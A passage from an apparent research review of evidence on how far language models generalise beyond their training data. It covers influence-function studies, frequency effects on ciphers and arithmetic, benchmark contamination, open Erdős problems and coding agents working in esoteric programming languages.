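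The new problems were also very similar to the old ones. Influence scores mostly did not correlate between different kinds of mathematics, so the study is evidence that models reuse a method with new numbers, and much weaker evidence that they combine methods. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found broader effects. Difficult mathematics examples and easy coding examples, in particular, improved reasoning in both domains. A security bypass would resemble the slope problems if it applied a documented method to a new product, but not if it depended on a new method.

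### How far to trust the estimates

Ruis and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for their results, that the models relied on rare documents missing from the 5 million sampled from the training data. They consider this less likely because the highly ranked documents were so relevant, and because many answers to individual steps were in the sample but did not rank highly. It also seems unlikely that a model would need a rare document to multiply small numbers.

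To simplify further, they treated the attention layers, which relate words to one another, as fixed, and ignored the influence of fine-tuning. They also estimated the effect of training documents on the probability of the text the model wrote, which is not quite the same as the effect on its ability to answer correctly. In a separate check on a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, removing the most influential fine-tuning examples and training again lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

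Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the sampling problem by scoring all 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared their influence method with BM25, a standard search technique that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated a fact. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, passages chosen by the influence method raised the probability of the right answer more than 2.5 times as much as those chosen by BM25.

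A document that states a fact does not always make the model more likely to give that fact. For instance, the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the passage ranked most influential was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have based its answer on the name. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the relevant fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer, though they still did not always state it.

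A more direct test requires knowing beforehand which documents taught the model something. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without chosen material and kept the cases that only the full model got right. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed material. For one grammatical pattern, the use of words like "few" after "there are", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that pattern. The figure was at most 30% for words like "himself" and at most 35% for facts about the world.

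Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. The method therefore seems good enough to show what kind of text matters on average, but a list of ten documents is poor evidence of where a particular answer came from.

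The retraining also shows why it is risky to assume that a model can't do something because the relevant sources are missing from its training text. The full Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text covered reasonably well right. The researchers then removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a known fact, along with many that mentioned only one half. The new model failed on 261 of the known facts but still got roughly 400 right. Some of these may have survived in wordings that the filter missed. Others may have been good guesses, since the test offered a list of possible answers, and removing text about one city could make another city's name easier to pick.

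### What ten times as many pictures buys

Influence functions take a lot of computation, so many researchers instead count how often something appears in the training data and compare that count with how well a model handles it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 34 models that connect pictures with text. Ten of them match images to captions and the rest generate images from descriptions, so none is a language model of the kind discussed so far.

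The researchers collected 4,029 concepts, such as types of fish or actions like diving, from 27 sets of test data. They counted the training examples in which a concept appeared in both the picture and its caption. Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of that count. For accuracy, we can write this as

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of examples and b is the gain from ten times as many. Suppose that a is 10% and b is 10 percentage points. A model would then recognise a concept 30% of the time after 100 examples, 40% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. Getting from 40% to 50% takes 9,000 more examples, and getting from 50% to 60% takes another 90,000.

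Udandarao and colleagues conclude that these models do not really show "zero-shot" generalisation, the ability to handle concepts they have never seen. The term often means only that the tester gave no worked examples, and a model can pass such a test after training on thousands of labelled pictures of the same thing. This is a good reason to distrust claims of untrained ability that rest only on the term "zero-shot".

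But the law only describes how performance varies among concepts that appear in the training data. It can't be applied to a concept that is completely absent, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The link between a fish's name and its appearance is also closer to a fact than to a procedure.

Another reason the trend may not show cause and effect is that common things may be easier to recognise and tend to come with more related material. If dogs appear more often than some rare fish, the data probably also contain more pictures of similar animals, more descriptions and more varied photographs. To test part of this explanation, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million training examples and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. A model trained on the rest showed the same trend, so near-copies of the test pictures don't fully explain it. They also found the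 trend in artificially generated data.

### Common and rare ciphers

We can better separate frequency from difficulty by comparing tasks that differ only in an arbitrary detail. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, like the code in talkie's programming problem. This time the model had to decode the message without running a program.

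The three most common shifts in ciphers on the web are 1, 3 and 13. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts but fewer than 3% with any other. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. The prompt named the shift and included an example, so the model did not have to work out the rule.

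McCoy and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. Pig Latin, a children's word game, moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "-ay". For comparison, the researchers invented a version that adds "-uv". The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on each pair.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
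| Make a word from a list of words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 39% | "-uv" version | 13% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 of it plus 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 of it plus 31 | 0% |

This is better evidence for the limit premise than the picture results, because the rare versions were not obviously harder. GPT-4 could presumably recite the alphabet and count to two, yet it could not reliably combine these skills. When it failed, it often wrote fluent English that had little to do with the message. One message, encoded with a shift of 12, said that something had not been planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

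Frequency did not fully explain GPT-4's results. The model did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 was by far the most common in C4, the public collection of web pages in which the researchers counted ciphers. They suggest that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not published, may have contained a different mix of documents.

These results seem to conflict with those on the slope problems, where models applied one method to many different numbers. The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. Ruis and colleagues kept only problems their models could already solve reliably, while McCoy and colleagues looked for tasks on which the models made mistakes. A model may have learned a general method for slopes but only a few separate letter tables for ciphers, so we can't assume that a model that generalises in one subject will do so in another.

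### The same ciphers with time to reason

Most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks disappeared within about a year. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. The model scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five kinds of task the paper compared. When asked to make a word from the second letters of a list of words, it was right 99.9% of the time.

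The difference returned when the tasks were harder. With ordinary sentences, the model decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13, but it did worse with 12 when the hidden message was an unlikely string of words. When all the words began with "i", it was also worse at sorting them into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order. Even where the scores were equal, it sometimes wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. Its accuracy on ciphers also depended on how probable the message was, ranging from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

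Anyone who concluded from GPT-4's 2% in 2023 that language models could decode only familiar ciphers would therefore have been wrong about o1, which was released the following year. Written reasoning may not explain the whole improvement, because o1's training data, which OpenAI has not published, might have included more ciphers. A model that can write and run code could also use a program to decode the text, since one written for a shift of 13 needs only one number changed to work for a shift of 2.

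### Searching the corpus for the answer

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to tell whether a model was reproducing patterns from its training text or producing something new. They used the Pythia models, whose training text of about 207 billion tokens is public. They paired phrases in test questions with phrases of similar meaning in the answers, then counted how often each pair appeared in the same training document.

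Suppose a phrase from a question appears in 1,000 documents and the matching answer phrase appears in 400 of them. Based on these counts, the answer phrase has a probability of 0.4. Wang and colleagues use the term distributional memorisation for cases where a model's own probabilities rank such pairs in nearly the same order as the counts do. They consider the model to have generalised more when the two rankings agree less.

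The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, above 0.35 on one version of the measure, and it grew as the models became larger. For translation and school mathematics problems it was not statistically significant. Larger models also produced more translation pairs that never appeared together in the training text. These results fit what Ruis and colleagues found with a different method, that models depend more on particular documents for facts than for mathematics.

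The results for mathematics are weak, though. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so for one comparison the researchers had to score how closely the models' reasoning resembled the correct working. Low agreement with phrase counts could mean that a model had learned a general method, or that it was making mistakes the counts didn't predict.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in sufficiently large models, scores on all four types of task rose with the number of related phrase pairs in the training text. This was true even for translation, where the model's wording did not follow the counts. More French text can make a model better at French sentences that nobody has written before, so a correlation between frequency and performance is compatible with generalisation. It doesn't show that the model needed the particular examples the researchers counted.

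### Frequency in newer models

Studies of models with public training data continue to find frequency effects. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and tested it on comparisons such as which of two countries is larger. In at least seven of nine such tasks, the model's choices throughout the first 1,000 training steps depended mainly on how often the training text mentioned each item. These steps are very early in training, so the result may not hold for the finished model.

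In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead of only counting what was in it. They measured how closely the word frequencies in a training collection matched those in a set of tests, using the average number of bits needed to encode each test word with a code designed for the training text. One bit less means the test's words are typically about twice as common in that text.

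The researchers ranked documents by how much each improved this match for seven tests. They then kept between 20% and 100% of a large web collection and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the match. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend, although they shared much of their vocabulary with the first seven.

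Kim and colleagues chose the documents themselves and kept the amount of training fixed, so their result is stronger evidence of cause than a simple correlation. It still doesn't show that the words made the difference, because documents with the right vocabulary are also likely to cover the right subjects in the right style. Nearly all of the test vocabulary also appeared in every collection they compared, so the experiments are about how often a model saw a word and don't show what it could do with words it had never seen.

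These studies show that frequency still matters in recent small models, but not how large the effect is in the strongest systems of 2026, which are much larger and have much more post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) offers a partial way to find out. Its developers published the training data for reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, so researchers can trace the models' written reasoning back to that data. For models with unpublished data, researchers have to estimate frequencies from public collections such as C4, as McCoy and colleagues did, but a technique that is rare on the public web may be common in a developer's own training examples.

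## Altered versions of familiar problems, and problems written after training

When a model's training data is private, researchers can change the test instead of searching the data. A model that only memorised the answers should score lower when the questions change but the method for solving them doesn't, while a model that learned the method should score about the same. Some researchers alter the rules or numbers in a familiar problem. Others write new problems of the same kind, or use problems that nobody had solved when training ended.

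A lower score on the new version can have three causes. Contamination may have inflated the original score. The new version may be harder, in which case people would also do worse on it. Or the model may have learned a method that works only under the usual conditions. Only this failure to generalise is direct evidence for the limit premise, so a study needs to rule out contamination and extra difficulty.

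### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 kinds of task that language models usually did well. They call the new versions counterfactual tasks because these depart from the conditions people normally assume. One is two-digit addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so nine is written as 10.

To add 57 and 26, we start with 7 + 6, which is thirteen. In base 10, we write 3 and carry 1 to get 83. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four units, so we write 4 and carry 1 to get 84. The only difference is that we carry at nine instead of ten.

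GPT-4 got every sum right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. To check whether it had misunderstood what base 9 means, the researchers also asked it which number comes after a given one. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding probably explains only a small part of the gap. The table gives its accuracy on two-digit sums in five bases.

| How GPT-4 answered | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
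|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100.0% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 1 worked example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. The common and rare ciphers showed the same kind of frequency effect.

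There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so GPT-4 could in principle have memorised all their sums in base 10. That is much less likely for four-digit numbers, which form 81 million pairs. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, but only 14.6% in base 9. It therefore seems to have had a fairly general method for base 10 that it could not reliably adapt to base 9. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and this extra difficulty may explain some of the gap.

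The failure looks less serious when the model is given worked examples. One example raised accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples more than doubled accuracy in base 9. The examples didn't change the model's weights, so it must already have had most of what it needed. But the improvement was levelling off by 16 examples, and the researchers doubted that more would close the gap.

They found a similar drop in programming when they tested a language they had invented, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. On 53 HumanEval problems where a correct Python program would fail under the new rule, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. Its pass@10 fell less, from 93.3% to 64.9%. No one had written programs in ThonPy before, but the rule itself was familiar, because R and MATLAB also count from 1.

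These results are good evidence that the models of 2023 often relied on methods specific to the usual conditions. They are a poor guide to the models of 2026, because o1 mostly closed the performance gap between common and rare ciphers within about a year, and reasoning models have probably made similar progress on addition.

### New school problems

Changing the rules of a task makes it hard to keep the difficulty the same. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) instead uses new problems with the same rules. By 2024, the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. The researchers commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k, to find out how much of that success came from contamination.

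Human annotators wrote the new problems without help from a language model, after seeing three GSM8k problems with a similar number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also made the answers similar in size to those in GSM8k, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,205 remained.

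The study then checked whether the new problems were harder. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. A separate group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models released before GSM8k was public also did about equally well on both sets. Extra difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop.

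The researchers tested models between April and July 2024. Some scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. With 1,205 problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the largest drops are too big to be chance. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems also tended to show larger drops, as we would expect if they had memorised some of it. The rank correlation was about 0.6, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

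The strongest models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

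Memorisation can inflate a model's score without accounting for most of its correct answers. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turns GSM8k problems into templates so that researchers can change the names and numbers automatically. The templates can produce a practically unlimited supply of new problems that are solved the same way as the originals. But Zhang and colleagues point out that tests of this kind cover only a small part of the possible problems, since each new problem is a variation on an old one. A model that has memorised the working for a template could pass by putting in the new numbers.

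Both tests exclude only the exact problems that the models may have seen in training. The models had probably read thousands of other school problems, so good results on GSM1k show that they could apply familiar arithmetic to a new story, but do not show that they could invent a technique.

### When the answers are public

Contamination remained a problem for much harder tests in 2026. SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test given to the fine-tuned version of talkie, has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model is given a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its solution. Because the projects are public, the training data may well include the repaired code.

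OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, original repair and hidden tests for each task, and 15 turns to draw out details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three tested models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

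The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it covered. These were tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. Others checked for features that were missing from the description.

Contamination can help a model pass flawed tests like these. One task required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced from memory the detail that the project had added a setting of that name in about version 4.1. A programmer working only from the description would not have had that information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

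Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so a few remembered details could make a large difference at that level. Memory may not explain all 31, since a model might guess a likely name. OpenAI published examples of recall but not the number of affected tasks for each model, so we can't subtract the effect of contamination from the scores.

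This weakens a common argument for transfer. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics and its SWE-bench score rises. The model may have become better at programming, or at using what it remembers about these particular projects. To find out which, the developer would need to test it on repairs made after the training data was collected, or on private code. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

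The flaws also make some failures uninformative. If 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the projects could score at most about 84% on the whole test. The remaining 16% would reflect faults in the test rather than a limit on what models can do.

### More layers of the same thing

Another way to alter a problem is to nest more of the same operations inside one another. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a paper mainly about rare programming languages, cites a 2026 study by a different Liu and colleagues, who tested whether leading models could recognise convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with x². The researchers made the functions more complicated by composing them, which means using the output of one as the input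 of the next.

With two layers, the models' F1 score was about 1.0, and with 100 layers it was about 0.2. The usual F1 score combines the share of functions a model calls convex that really are convex with the share of convex functions it finds. A score of 1 means both are 100%, and a score of 0.2 means at least one is 20% or lower.

Functions with 100 layers must be very rare in any training data, but they are also harder, since each layer is another chance to make a mistake. The poor results could come from this difficulty as well as from a failure to generalise. A person working through such functions without notes would probably do badly too.

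Another experiment suggests that such limits depend heavily on how the model works through the problem. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested models on short Python functions that call one another. For example, lamp adds 2 to a number, door applies lamp and adds 3, and bell applies door and adds 1, so bell(4) is 10. When eight publicly available models had to work out eight layers in a single call, they were right between 1% and 15% of the time. When they worked out one layer per call, starting each time from the previous result, they were right between 43% and 99% of the time.

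One of these models, Mistral-Small-24B, got 70% of the chains right even with 24 layers. If errors were independent, it was right about 98.5% of the time on each layer. Splitting the problem barely helped three OLMo-2 models, which scored at most 6% on eight layers either way. Splitting can't help much when a model is unreliable on the parts, and these models got no more than 59% of even the two-layer problems right when the researchers split them.

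Accuracy can depend on the type of data as well as the number of nested functions. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested whether a model could predict the output of short programs. The model was right every time with five nested functions on numbers, lists and several other kinds of data. With functions on strings of text, its accuracy fell from 75% at two layers to 25% at five. If errors at each layer were independent, accuracy at five layers would have been about 49%, so the model became less reliable at each text operation as more layers were added. Composition in general can't have been the problem, since the model handled five layers of other data perfectly.

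The last two studies did not test the strongest models of 2026, and even the models they tested had no single depth at which composition stopped working. I would therefore treat the drop at 100 layers as specific to those models and conditions. A system that carries out a long computer procedure by running each step and reading the output is closer to the one-layer-per-call test than to the single-call test.

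### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers can be more confident that an answer was not in a model's training data if no one knew it when the model was trained. Mathematics has many unsolved problems, but announcements of solutions are hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI claimed results on ten open problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, but none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

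*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists further gaps in evidence of this kind, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, so we don't know how many problems a model attempted. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. Parts of a solution may already be in the literature.

A project called First Proof avoids some of these difficulties. Mathematicians supply problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, so models can't have read the answers. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade on seven of them. Nature reported that the best system, built around ChatGPT by a team at ETH Zurich, solved six.

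Adamczewski and Bloom used problems that were still open. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of questions, and Bloom runs a website that collects them. Among the 652 still unsolved in August 2026, Bloom looked for problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a leading journal. His selection became 68 formal statements. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean. It had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

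A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. The two successes are strong by the standards of this subject, because no document contained either solution. The failures are harder to interpret. Mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, in many cases for decades, so the models could have failed only because the problems are hard.

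The Lean requirement may also hide some partial success. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier solution by an OpenAI model. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the formal version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings raised Astra's total to five. It solved two of the extra problems in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at each could easily have failed. The researchers' 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems all failed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

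By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the test's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The result of two out of 68 therefore measured what one model did under a fixed budget, not a lasting limit. The solutions are now public, so future models may learn them in training, and testers will have to leave those problems out.

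### New answers from familiar methods

An open problem has no complete solution in the literature, but the methods needed to solve it may already be in textbooks. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed.

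One of Astra's extra solutions shows how this can happen. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture states that if a graph has n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, it contains every tree with k points, as long as n is at least k. For k = 3, the only tree is two edges that share a point. A graph with more than n/2 edges must contain this tree, because n points allow at most n/2 edges that don't share any points.

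Astra's proof counts the same collection in two ways. Put the n points in any order and mark a later point that shares an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, there are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this, where (n − 1)! is the number of ways to order n − 1 points. The proof then shows, by building up the tree step by step, that a graph without the tree allows at most (k − 2)n! ways. Together these give

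2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

The proof counts one collection in two ways and builds up a result step by step. Both are standard techniques that would appear many times in the mathematical text a model is trained on. The difficult part was finding a collection for which they worked, which mathematicians had not managed in more than sixty years. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

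Astra also solved the two problems from the main test repeatedly, and on a first look its proofs seem to use three distinct arguments for each. That would be odd if it were reciting a lost solution from its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that mathematicians have not yet fully studied the proofs, and that experts can take time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. But even a rearrangement would contradict the limit premise, because the model would have combined known techniques into a proof that was not in its training data.

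## Unfamiliar programming languages and games, with and without tools

An open mathematical problem is new, but a model has read a great deal about the notation and standard techniques. Other researchers remove that familiarity by setting simple tasks in programming languages that hardly anyone uses, or games whose rules the player has to discover. The programming tests are fairer than talkie's attempts at Python because the models are much stronger and have a guide to the language.

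### Simple problems in strange languages

Sharma and Chopra built EsoLang-Bench from 80 short problems, ranging from adding two integers to classic textbook algorithms. A model has to solve them in five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. The researchers estimated how rare these languages are by counting the projects tagged with each language's name on GitHub, the main site where programmers publish code.

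| Language | How a program works | Tagged projects |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary, for comparison | 684,596 |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change a row of memory cells | 2,028 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 125 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and the program can run in any of four directions | 86 |
| Unlambda | Everything consists of functions applied to other functions | 25 |
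| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and the dialogue changes each character's value | 11 |

Python therefore has between about 340 and 62,000 times as many tagged projects as these languages.

Five models received a guide to the language and a description of each problem. A program had to pass six tests to count as a solution. The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result under any form of prompting was 11.2%, in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter in these languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

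Adding three worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the gain in their results table appears to be only about 0.25 points across all models and languages, or five more solved problems out of 2,000. Sampling eight answers per problem also helped little. GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 rose from 5.0% at pass@1 to 8.8% at pass@8.

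The score of zero in Whitespace is suspicious, though. An appendix lists the worked examples for that language under the names of three problems from the test. If those problems stayed in the test, a model could have solved them by copying the examples, but none did. Sharma and Chopra found that models kept adding visible text, such as an introductory sentence, which made the interpreter (the program that runs the code) reject the answer. The models may therefore have failed at least partly at writing invisible characters rather than at working out what the program should do.

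### The same languages with a computer to work on

In the follow-up study *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. A coding agent is a model combined with software that lets it edit files and run commands. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow, and kept the other four languages.

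Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It could run its programs any number of times and keep its files from one problem to the next, but it could submit only three attempts at each problem for testing. The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
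| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

Two repeat sessions changed each result by at most two problems out of 80. The agents differed far more in unfamiliar languages than on familiar work. On SWE-bench Verified, the six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another. Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.4 points behind Opus 4.6 on that test, but 65 points behind in Brainfuck. A high score on ordinary programming tests is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do in a language it barely knows.

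### Brainfuck by hand and by generator

GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, and its results in Brainfuck show how much the conditions matter. A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Commands between square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. Sharma and Chopra print one model's failed first attempt at adding two integers:

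`,>,[<+>-]<.`

This program reads two characters into neighbouring cells, adds the second to the first, one unit at a time, and prints the result. Because computers store characters as code numbers, if someone types 23 to add 2 and 3, the program adds the codes 50 and 51 and prints the character with code 101, the letter e. A correct program has to convert characters into numbers, handle minus signs and totals above 255, and convert the answer back into digits, using the same eight commands.

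Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand for this problem and failed. It then wrote a Python program that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. Sharma and colleagues call this method metaprogramming and the Python program a generator. The generator names the cells and tracks the current position. To get from cell 3 to cell 7, for instance, it subtracts 3 from 7 and writes four `>` commands. Once the agent has a working function for copying a cell or adding two digits, it can reuse that function in every later problem.

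GPT-5.4 built a very similar generator, although the instructions in the main test did not suggest building one. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the model solved under different conditions.

| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Language guide only, one attempt | 2 |
| Language guide and up to five revisions after feedback | 5 |
| Coding tools, but Brainfuck written directly | 29 |
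| Coding tools, with a generator allowed | 79 |

Writing the generator in a familiar language other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems when it had to use JavaScript and 79 when it had to use Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 64 with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, but only 27 when it wrote Brainfuck directly.

It would be wrong to credit the whole rise from 5 to 79 to the generator, because the two studies differed in several other ways:

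- The first study treated every problem separately, whereas the agents in the second could build on their earlier work.
- The first allowed five revisions. The second allowed unlimited trial runs before each of three submissions.
- The first study's feedback showed the model the test inputs and the correct outputs. Agents in the second never saw the tests and had to invent their own, which made this part harder for them.
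- Both studies limited a single response to 32,000 tokens, but an agent in the second could take as many turns as it needed.
- The language guides differed. For Whitespace, the first study's interpreter rejected visible characters, while the second study's guide describes them as ignored.

The comparison between 29 and 79 is cleaner because both results come from the second study. But the researchers enforced the ban on generators by removing the command line, which agents otherwise used to test their work, so some of the drop of 50 problems may be due to weaker testing. This detail is in an appendix; the main text describes the ban as the only change. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim about generators to Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where programs are long and one misplaced symbol can break them.

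### Why advice failed and code worked

To test whether the weaker agents did worse only because they had not thought of writing a generator, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them detailed advice on how to write one. For Brainfuck, the advice was to write Python that produces Brainfuck and to store each decimal digit separately, and it listed the functions to build and the cases to test. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of working code taken from the stronger agents' sessions. The library contained no solutions to the test problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

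| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The likely reason is that the hard part was building the tools correctly. If a generator's function for adding two digits has a mistake, every program that uses it will be wrong. The session logs support this explanation. Agents that received the advice usually accepted it and started a generator, but then produced faulty Brainfuck, missed unusual cases or patched the output by hand.

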